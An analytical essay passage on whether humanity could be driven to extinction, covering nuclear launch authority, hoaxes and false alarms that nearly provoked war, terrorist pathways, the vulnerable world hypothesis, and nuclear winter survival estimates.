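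Many people who worry about sole authority dislike relying on generals to resist it. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman call military disobedience without clear legal backing both unreliable and bad for the constitution. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, argue more generally that checking contentious policies is a job for elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public. An army that gets used to overruling elected leaders is itself dangerous. But elections and courts work over months or years, and if a leader orders a launch when there is no crisis, the officers may be the only check.

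### The nuclear codes rumour of April 2026

In April 2026 a story spread that an American general had stopped a nuclear order, but nobody has corroborated it. If true, it would be the most important evidence on this question.

The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. On 7 April, Amnesty International USA's *Joint Letter of 200+ Organizations and Experts* (2026) protested against Trump's threat that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not meet his demands. Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, then said on a podcast that, according to "one report", Trump had wanted to use the nuclear codes at a White House meeting on 18 April. In this account, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, stood up and said no.

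Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, found no credible report that this had happened. Johnson soon wrote on a blog that the report was unconfirmed. In a similar story, which had appeared on X on 19 April marked "CONFIRMED", Caine stormed out of the meeting. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) also rejected that story, although news coverage had described real disagreements within the administration about military action. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*, a White House spokesperson told Newsweek that Johnson's claim was false.

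Johnson named no source for the story, and reporters covering those meetings found nothing similar. These are stronger reasons to doubt it than the White House's denial, since any administration would deny such a thing. The story also fits badly with how the system works. Johnson said that Caine had invoked a privilege as head of the military, but the chairman has no such privilege and is not in the chain of command. Caine could have objected and warned that a strike would be illegal. The rumour should not count as evidence that a president tried to launch a strike or that a general would stop one.

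The public worry behind the rumour was real and lasting. In May, Slovic and McDermott warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that Trump showed many of the psychological characteristics that may lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. In October, Trump said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran*, 2026).

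Less than two weeks later, Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) alleged that Trump had made several threats to use nuclear weapons after the midterm elections. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026) reported that more than 200 groups then asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson claimed that a strike might be only days away. Cole (2026), in *Trump threatens to give Iran "the hammer" as Carlson alleges nuclear plot*, notes that Carlson offered no evidence, though the post had more than 48 million views by 2 November. These claims were all about a reckless use of nuclear weapons in a regional war, not about anyone wanting human extinction.

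### Who decides in other countries

The American rule is unusual mainly in how openly officials discuss it. *The Finger on the Button* (2019), by Jeffrey Lewis and Bruno Tertrais, compares the nuclear-armed states, and Knight-Boyle draws on it for the American case. Governments publish little about their arrangements, so parts of the table below are informed guesses by outsiders.

| State | Who can order nuclear use |
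|---|---|
| France | The president |
| Britain | The prime minister, who also leaves sealed letters on the submarines in case an attack destroys the government |
| Russia | The president; outsiders disagree on whether the defence minister or chief of the general staff must also take part |
| China | Probably the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs |
| India | A political council that the prime minister chairs |
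| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and military chiefs that the prime minister chairs |
| Israel | Not public; probably the prime minister with senior ministers |
| North Korea | Kim Jong-un; a 2022 law also provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system |

On paper, India and Pakistan come closest to requiring several people to agree. But the members of both countries' committees belong to the executive or the armed forces, which is consistent with the 2010 study that van Buuren cites. How much a committee restrains its chair depends on whether its members dare to disagree. Ministers who lead rival parties in a coalition might well refuse, but commission members who all owe their careers to one man probably would not.

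China and India also have declared policies against first use, though India's has some exceptions. A policy can't physically stop a launch, but it would give their officers a simple reason to question an order that came without an attack. The United States has never made such a promise, so American officers would have to rely on the vaguer idea of extreme circumstances.

North Korea has the weakest screening of leaders and probably the weakest check on an order, but it has only a small share of the world's warheads. The United States and Russia have most of them, so their screening and checks matter most for the risk of extinction.

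### Proposals for reform

A 2023 Chicago Council poll found that 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president having sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Three kinds of proposal would bring more people into the decision.

The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025, would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. Representative Scott Peters introduced a milder bill that May, which would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Betts and Waxman would have the defence secretary certify that the order was valid and the attorney general certify that it was legal, except during an enemy attack. Brookings suggested that any nuclear strike should need approval from a smaller group, either a majority of six congressional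 leaders or two Supreme Court justices. They would decide only whether the president had a reasonable case that the strike was a last resort.

Defenders of the present system mainly object that delay weakens deterrence. An enemy who believed that the United States could not respond in time might be more tempted to attack. If the second person were dead, unreachable or opposed to the launch, the country might be unable to respond at all. This is a strong objection to requiring two people for every launch, but a much weaker one to requiring them only for first strikes.

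Knight-Boyle replies that the line between a first strike and retaliation is not always clear. Officials might have to argue about whether an attack was imminent while missiles were being fuelled, and the confusion could spread down the chain of command. She also thinks that giving an unelected official an effective veto would be constitutionally and democratically doubtful, and that a presidential appointee would be a poor check anyway. She finds serious drawbacks in every alternative and concludes that the only full solution is to eliminate nuclear weapons.

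The argument about blurred lines is persuasive for a crisis but weak when nobody could claim that an attack was imminent. The complaint about unelected officials also seems overstated, since unelected officers already have to decide whether an order is legal. Certification would give that task to civilians advised by lawyers, and would give officers a clear legal reason to wait. Appointees may be too loyal to block a reckless strike that the president badly wants, but they would have a strong reason to block one that they thought would kill their own children.

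Other proposals aim to prevent a hasty launch. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina would take land-based missiles off alert, so that no president could fire them within minutes of a warning. Weaver objects that the guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off, and that both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. Feaver favours missile defences good enough to give the president time to think, though these could prompt Russia and China to build more missiles. Either idea might prevent a mistaken launch, and taking missiles off alert would also slow a deliberate one, but missile defences would not restrain a president who meant to strike first.

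None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. Resistbot's *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition for the Markey and Lieu bill, says the bill has no Republican cosponsor in either chamber. Versions of the bill have been before Congress since at least 2019, and the current one will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The war with Iran has shown how far Congress is from being able to limit the president's nuclear authority. In June 2026 both chambers voted to end American involvement, by 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate. *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran* (Murray, 2026) reports that this was the first time both had done so. The war continued because the resolution did not have the force of law, according to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026). A bill limiting the president's nuclear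 authority would need either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and the June majorities were far short of two-thirds.

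## Attempts that need no political office

The obstacles described so far (parties, voters, colleagues and officers) would not matter to someone who could cause extinction without holding office or controlling anyone who does. Such a person might trick governments into fighting a nuclear war, or privately build a weapon deadly enough to cause extinction without any government's help.

Kallenborn and Ackerman sort these possibilities into four kinds. In a direct attack, a group uses its own weapon. In an indirect attack, it gets states to use theirs. A spoiler is sabotage that stops people from averting an existing danger, such as an approaching asteroid. Systemic harm is an unintended effect of ordinary terrorism, for instance when a government becomes so absorbed in hunting terrorists that it neglects a worse threat.

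They apply three tests to each kind: how much the group must want extinction or the collapse of civilisation, how much skill and money it needs, and how far success depends on circumstances it does not control. Their assessment is preliminary, and in outline it comes to this:

| Pathway | Motive required | Capability required | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Strong | Extraordinary | Lower than for the others |
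| Indirect attack | Strong | High, including a deep understanding of how states behave | High; needs a tense moment between nuclear powers |
| Spoiler | Usually strong, but sometimes another grievance is enough | Often modest | Very high; needs a danger that is already close |
| Systemic harm | None | Anything from low to high | Very high |

The less capable an attacker is, the more they depend on circumstances. An assassin with a pistol could set off a war between great powers, but only if those powers were already close to fighting. A weapon that worked in any circumstances would take far more skill and money than terrorist groups have had. Needing either great capability or rare circumstances makes success less likely, which helps explain Kallenborn and Ackerman's low overall estimate.

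### Catalytic war

Only states have enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, so a private group's only nuclear option is an indirect attack. Cold War strategists worried about something similar, which they called catalytic war. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* defines it as a nuclear war that a third party provokes between two powers. The main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being changed itself. An omnicidal actor would not need to come through unharmed, which removes one reason for holding back.

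No catalytic war has ever happened, and many strategists thought the idea unworkable. One reason is that a government that can survive a first strike has time to find out who attacked it. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis before the mid-1960s, by which time both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack and hit back. Missile submarines were especially important because an enemy could not find them all. Bostrom then imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would fear losing everything if it waited, and a third party's provocation would be far more dangerous than it is now.

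Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that the old idea of catalytic nuclear war deserves another look, because false information now spreads faster and leaders under pressure rely on quick, intuitive judgements. An incident in 2016 gives this some support. After a website reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria, Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious. A quick check would have exposed it, since it attributed the threat to an Israeli defence minister who had left office months earlier. But Pakistan's minister had only posted a message, and the two countries were not in a crisis with each other.

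An indirect attack, which deceives a leader into giving the order, would get around two of the strongest obstacles to extinction. Screening leaders for a wish to cause extinction would not help, because the deceived leader would not have that wish. Almost all officers would obey the order if they believed their country was under attack. To protect against this kind of deception, someone has to check the facts before the leader acts.

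### The hoax call of November 2008

The best-known test of such checking came after ten gunmen attacked Mumbai on 26 November 2008 and killed about 170 people. India blamed militants based in Pakistan. On 28 November, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. According to the Stimson Center's *The Unfinished Crisis*, the account that reached a White House official was that India would attack the next day.

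Zardari believed the caller. RNZ, citing a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the air force went on its "highest alert" for 24 hours. According to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, Pakistani officials said that fighters had taken off. Pakistan also told governments from China to the United States that India had decided to go to war.

The news alarmed Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, partly because it contradicted everything Indian officials had been telling her for two days. NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, which draws on her memoir, reports that she had trouble reaching Mukherjee. When she did, he was campaigning in his constituency. Oneindia (2011), drawing on the same book, reports that he asked her whether he would be outside New Delhi if India were about to start a war. Rice still cut short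 a trip to Europe and flew to both capitals in early December.

Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, said that India learned of the call from friendly third countries, then told them and Pakistan that it was a hoax. Pakistan's alarm therefore seems to have reached India through other governments, a slow and unreliable route between two nuclear powers. Mukherjee found it worrying that a neighbouring state might even consider acting on such a call.

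A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant then in a Pakistani prison over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. According to the article, he first called Mukherjee's office pretending to be Zardari, but Indian officials began to verify the call and did not put him through. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him. Of the four senior people Dawn says he tried, he reached the two in his own country, Zardari and the head of Pakistan's army.

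The story rests on unnamed investigators, and the Pakistani army's spokesman did not believe that the call to the army chief had happened. Pakistan's government also insisted at the time that the call to Zardari was genuine. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) quotes Pakistan's information minister as saying that it came from "a verified official phone number" of India's foreign ministry. Dawn's investigators concluded that the call from the ministry was Indian officials ringing back to check on the man who had claimed to be Zardari. India's attempt to verify the caller may therefore have made the hoax look more convincing to Pakistan.

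Indian officials added to the confusion. According to an American embassy cable reproduced in Scoop's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008), a senior official in the Indian foreign ministry told the Americans on 1 December that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari. India's national security adviser denied it later that day, and the official corrected herself on 3 December. The ambassador suspected that she had seen notes prepared in case Zardari rang, and had assumed from them that the conversation took place.

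Rice's memoir gives another possible source of the alarm. Mukherjee had spoken to Pakistan's foreign minister on the evening of 28 November, and told Rice that the minister had taken some stern words the wrong way. The minister said in public that Mukherjee had made no threats. The Pakistani government could have been reacting to both this conversation and a fake one on the same day.

No war followed, mainly because India was not preparing one. India's foreign secretary told the American ambassador that "no one is mobilising", and the Americans could compare what each side was saying. A warning of an attack tomorrow also loses its force if tomorrow passes quietly. None of these accounts describes Pakistan preparing nuclear weapons, and moving from an air force alert to a nuclear launch would take several more decisions. Even so, the call got one government to take a military step within hours,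 at almost no cost to the caller. The caller had no known wish to end humanity, and Dawn describes the aim as raising tension between India and Pakistan.

### False alarms

The hoax left governments about a day to check, but a warning of missiles already in flight leaves only minutes, and several such warnings have been false. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. The alarm ended within minutes, after officers checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles and found that none had. The screens had been showing data from a training exercise that had got into the live system.

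On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations between the superpowers were very bad, and Nautilus quotes a description of the Soviet Union as "on hair-trigger alert" and expecting an attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

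In 1979 and 1983 the people on duty had a second source of information and sensibly consulted it. Petrov also had to rely on judgement, since he could not be sure until radar could confirm or rule out an attack. A different officer might have passed the warning to his superiors, though the Soviet leaders would still have had to believe it and decide to launch.

The record of false alarms is biased towards those that ended well, because one that led to a general nuclear war would have left few people to record it. These cases therefore cannot show that checking always works. The bias is only partial, because a mistake that led to a single launch or a limited exchange would be very well known, and there has been none in about 80 years.

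### Why a third party cannot count on leaders

Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that indirect attacks would work, because such attacks depend on particular leaders reacting in particular ways. The victim of a provocation must blame the wrong state and choose nuclear retaliation before the truth comes out. The accused state must then retaliate in kind instead of denying responsibility. This is likely only when two nuclear powers are already on very bad terms. Kallenborn and Ackerman also discuss interference with warning or command systems, which would take exceptional expertise because these systems are among the best protected in the world.

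An example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose that a convincing deception in a calm year has a 1 in 10 chance of making the victim blame the wrong state. The victim then has a 1 in 100 chance of launching before anyone corrects the mistake, and a launch has a 1 in 2 chance of leading to general war. The overall chance of general war is 1 in 2,000. In a grave crisis, the first two chances might rise to 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, which would make the overall chance 1 in 40, or fifty times as high. If 1 in 100 general wars left no survivors, each convincing deception during a crisis would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing extinction.

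That is much higher than the figure of 5 in a billion for an individual leader, but the two are not directly comparable. The leader's figure includes how rare it is to want to kill everyone, while this one assumes that somebody wants to and has already produced a deception that works. Few people could produce one. The hoaxer of 2008 was helped by a massacre two days earlier and a president who took the call, but caused only an air force alert.

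A small group without political office once set off a world war, though it did not intend to. On 28 June 1914, conspirators murdered the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo, and by early August most of Europe's great powers were at war. The conspirators wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule.

The murder mattered so much because Austria-Hungary's leaders already wanted to crush Serbia, and Germany promised to support them. In the roughly twenty years before 1914, assassins had also killed a French president, an Austrian empress, an Italian king and an American president, and none of those murders started a great war. A group that hoped to repeat Sarajevo could not reliably tell whether an assassination would lead to war. Governments can reduce the danger by making sure they can reach each other directly during crises, when a deception is most likely to work.

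### Sabotage and side effects

Spoilers are the pathway that worries Kallenborn and Ackerman most, because they need so little skill. A spoiler stops other people from dealing with a separate danger to humanity. In a University at Albany interview, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023), Ackerman calls spoilers much more plausible than a direct attack, but adds that the other danger must already have arisen.

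Kallenborn and Ackerman's main example is sabotage of a space mission to deflect an asteroid. Someone who damaged the rocket when there was no time to prepare another could be responsible for billions of deaths without hurting anyone directly. This requires a large asteroid to be heading for the Earth. Astronomers estimate that one a kilometre or more across hits about once in half a million years, so the chance of one arriving during any given fifty years is about 1 in 10,000. An asteroid one or two kilometres wide would also probably not cause extinction, as Kallenborn and Ackerman write only that it would kill a substantial fraction of the world's population.

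Most other protective efforts are harder to ruin because people can try again. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, governments could hold another within weeks. Peace talks between nuclear powers are a more serious case because they can be difficult to revive once they collapse. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter version of the research, points out that a nationalist group might wreck a fragile settlement only because it disliked the terms. Such a group would not need to want extinction or even a nuclear war. Somebody who did want extinction would still have to rely on the two governments to fight.

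Systemic harm is even less useful as a plan. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways a terrorist attack could cause it. The attack might lead governments to restrict research that would later have helped against a natural disaster. It might draw money and attention away from other dangers, as counterterrorism did in the United States after September 2001. Or it might provoke a government into doing something reckless in pursuit of the attackers. These are good reasons for governments to keep their response to terrorism in proportion. But the harm depends on a second disaster that the terrorists neither cause nor foresee, so this pathway slightly raises the overall risk of extinction but doesn't give an omnicidal actor a way to cause it.

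### If mass destruction became cheap

A direct attack is the only route that would avoid governments altogether. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what would happen if technology made such an attack possible for many people. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

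Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had been different and anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have banned research or tried to confiscate glass, but the secret would have got out. Sooner or later, people would have destroyed many cities out of hatred, for money, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom counts it as luck that real bombs are hard to make, because nobody knew this before the research was done.

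Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone abhors, and states have no dependable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

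The argument is essentially about numbers. If *N* people are able to carry out an attack and each is willing with independent probability *p*, then

P(at least one is willing) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| People able to do it | If 1 in a billion is willing | If 1 in a million is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 63% | Almost certain |

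The first row roughly describes the present situation with nuclear arsenals. Bostrom likewise says that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million of them would choose to do it. The rarity of such people protects humanity only while few people have the means. In the lower rows, screening leaders would make no difference, because people willing to make the attempt would not need to become leaders first.

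But ability and willingness may not be independent. Aum Shinrikyo's beliefs seem to have made it worse at building weapons, and if that is typical, the true chances are lower than the table's estimates. An attack that needed a team would be even less likely.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is also well below extinction. He counts anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15 percent is about 1.2 billion people, and almost 7 billion would survive. Hundreds of people who each destroyed a city would meet this threshold without nearly killing everyone. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, about extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but does not rely on it. So the hypothesis could be true even if no small group could ever cause extinction.

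The historical record so far counts against the hypothesis, since groups with world-ending ambitions have fallen far short of the capability they needed. But those groups had only the technology of their time, so thirty years of failures are much weaker evidence about the next thirty years than about the past thirty. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that a weapon nobody has invented poses no risk, but that the risk rises as soon as somebody invents it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) is more sceptical that technology is moving in this direction, and warns against relying too heavily on government to prevent it.

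Biotechnology is the main practical concern. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it the only existing technology with which a private group could plausibly threaten humanity directly. They report that some experts think technical obstacles will persist, especially for people outside government, while others expect the obstacles to fall as knowledge and equipment spread. Natural limits and public health measures also make it hard for any disease to kill everyone. In September 2023, Ackerman told Stone that existential terrorism was not something to lose sleep over at the moment. AI that helps small groups could change that assessment.

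Bostrom suggests some limited precautions, such as checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and restricting the most sensitive equipment and services to a few closely monitored providers. He thinks full protection against this kind of black ball would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, perhaps starting before the technology existed. The limited precautions seem worth having even if the hypothesis is false, because they would also help prevent much smaller attacks. Worldwide surveillance is much harder to justify, because it would give enormous power to whoever ran it, and existing ways of keeping dangerous people out of high office are not good enough to make that safe. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that governments could adopt it out of sincere fear of terrorism and that authoritarians could then use it to take total control.

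## Whether a nuclear war would leave survivors

The last condition for extinction is that a general nuclear war leaves nobody alive, which depends partly on how many weapons there are. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 already with operational forces. The remaining 2,442 warheads were retired and waiting for dismantlement. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) break the same totals down by country in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which they have since updated.

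| State | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

Most of these governments publish little about their arsenals, so the figures are estimates. The total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, which means the first warnings of nuclear winter concerned arsenals nearly six times as large as today's. According to SIPRI, the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in the past year.

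### Blast, fallout and soot

The heat and shock of a nuclear explosion can kill people and start fires kilometres away. If all 12,187 warheads were spread evenly over the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land, each would have to kill everyone in about 12,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Qatar. Explosions alone therefore could not kill everyone, although they could kill hundreds of millions of people in cities.

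Fallout is radioactive dust from the explosions. The most dangerous part lands nearby within about a day, while finer particles spread around the world. Its radiation drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. Research gives little support to the scenario in Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, in which drifting fallout kills the last people in Australia. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, puts deaths from fallout at about a tenth of those from the explosions. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the world has too few warheads to irradiate all its usable farmland.

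Soot could reach much further. Smoke from burning cities might rise into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. It could stay there for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight. Crops would then fail in countries that no weapon had hit. Toon thinks that this cooling, together with the breakdown of society, could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, a number "approaching the population of the planet", but says these deaths are difficult to predict.

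### How many people might starve

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, cites the best-known estimates of deaths from a nuclear winter. Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

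Xia's team, which included Toon, began with six possible amounts of soot in the stratosphere and used a climate model to estimate how each would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. It then used these changes in models of the main crops and ocean fishing to estimate how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food. The estimates below assume that international food trade stops and that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. They also assume that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to live on and gives everyone else none.

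| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger case | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger case | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan, larger case | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
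| United States, its allies, Russia and China | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the last case, farming regions would cool by almost 15°C on average at the worst point. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age. Crops would yield about 90 percent fewer calories three to four years after the war, and the United States and Russia would each lose about 99 percent of their food.

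Even so, many people would be alive after two years. The study used a world population of 6.7 billion, so about 1.36 billion would still have food. Even if all 360 million people killed directly came from that group, about 1 billion would remain. Australia would do best, because its wheat would suffer little and might grow better in cooler weather. New Zealand would also have smaller losses than most countries.

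That billion counts the people still alive at the end of the second year, but harvests would be at their worst in the third and fourth. The model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach crops through a damaged ozone layer. Few countries would ration food as efficiently as it assumes. On the other hand, the model excludes adaptations such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors, but it would have to be enormous for the true number of survivors to be zero.

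### The dispute over soot

The famine estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which scientists dispute. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the explosions, fires and rising smoke in the smallest India–Pakistan case. Earlier researchers had assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would rise high into the atmosphere. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removes it. Global temperatures changed noticeably for five years at most, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

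When the team started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, the results were similar to those of the earlier studies. The two sides therefore largely agree about the effects of soot at that height, but disagree about how cities would burn. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), published by a research centre at Nagasaki University, also attributes their opposite conclusions to different assumptions about the fires and the soot they produce.

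The Los Alamos result has a serious weakness because the team simulated smoke rising through dry air, as Tarshish and Romps pointed out in 2022. Real air contains moisture, which releases heat as it condenses and so lifts the smoke higher. But clouds also produce rain, which could wash out some of the soot before it reached the stratosphere, and nobody knows how much.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists are still divided over the climate effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review of the evidence that the US Congress requested in 2021, did not settle the dispute. Its committee assessed existing research but did no modelling of its own, and its instructions excluded fallout.

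The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads. All the explosions would be in the Northern Hemisphere. The committee assumed that countries would use about half of their weapons and keep the rest to deter others, so its largest war has fewer than half of the 4,400 warheads in Xia's largest case. According to the committee, today's plausible wars are far smaller than the ones researchers studied in the 1980s.

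The committee found that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but know much less about how modern cities would burn or how people and governments would react. The uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to the famine, so nobody can predict precisely how many people a given war would kill. The committee recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

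This dispute matters a great deal for whether a nuclear war would starve billions of people in countries that had no part in it, but less for whether it would cause extinction. Most people outside the warring countries would survive a regional war if the Los Alamos team is right, and even if Xia's team is right, about a billion people would still be alive two years after a much larger one. But the Los Alamos team did not study a war between the United States and Russia, so its result is not direct evidence that such a war would be mild.

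### The arithmetic of survival

RAND found that using the world's whole nuclear stockpile would probably not cause human extinction, mainly because people are so numerous and widely spread. Vermeer adds that even the worst nuclear fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Toon uses the same asteroid as a warning, because it wiped out about 75 percent of known species. But some scholars cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that some humans would survive even an impact of that size.

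If a disaster kills a fraction *d* of a population of 8 billion, then

Survivors = 8 billion × (1 − d)

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Vermeer puts the population that could eventually revive the species at a few thousand, fewer than the survivors in the last row. Xia's largest war scenario kills at most 85 percent of people within two years, a smaller share than in the first row. So a death toll "approaching the population of the planet" could still be far from extinction. If 95 percent of people died, 400 million would remain, more than live in the United States today.

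The last few survivors would be the hardest to kill. The first to die would mostly be people in cities near the explosions and people who depended on imported food. As deaths mounted, more of those left would be people who had food stores, fishing boats or farmland in mild climates, or whose neighbours did. Famine also becomes less severe for the living as the population falls. The food that 8 billion people eat in one day would feed 800,000 people for about 27 years. Much of it would spoil or be out of reach, but the survivors would need only a small part to get through the worst years.

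New Zealand is a useful example because it is remote and normally exports food. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) examined how it would cope if all trade stopped. With 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, the frost-resistant crops it now grows would fall 71 percent short of feeding its population. That would be a terrible famine, but those crops would still feed about 1.5 million people, without counting milk, meat, fish or any extra planting.

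Governments could save many more people by preparing. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examined whether people could live on foods they could still produce in a dark, cold world, assuming the same 150 million tonnes of soot. It found that these diets could avoid life-threatening deficiencies if countries prepared and responded well. The main doubt is whether enough industry, energy and trade would survive to produce and distribute the food.

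### Whether the survivors would last

People who survived the first few years might still die out later. *Is nuclear deterrence worth extinction risk?* argues that extinction would be reasonably likely if too few people could gather in one place, and cites estimates of the minimum ranging from 150 to 40,000. For example, 800,000 survivors could fill twenty towns of 40,000 people. If they lived in 4,000 isolated villages of 200 instead, each village would meet the lowest estimate but not the highest.

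The lower estimates seem more relevant to whether anyone would survive. Genetic studies suggest that no more than a few hundred people founded the Māori population of New Zealand, which had grown to perhaps 100,000 by the time Europeans arrived. However, those settlers were skilled sailors and farmers, and they did not face a nuclear winter. Isolated villages could also regain contact within a few years, since people can walk long distances and many would have boats.

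The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has considered almost exactly this case, in which a severe nuclear winter and other weapons kill 99.99 percent of humanity, wreck much of the world's infrastructure and leave 800,000 people alive. She thinks it fairly unlikely that humanity would go extinct as a direct result. She expects hundreds of thousands of the survivors to live on leftover food and supplies until they learn to farm and fish. Her estimate is rough and depends on how quickly people who have never grown food could learn, but some survivors would already know how and could teach the others.

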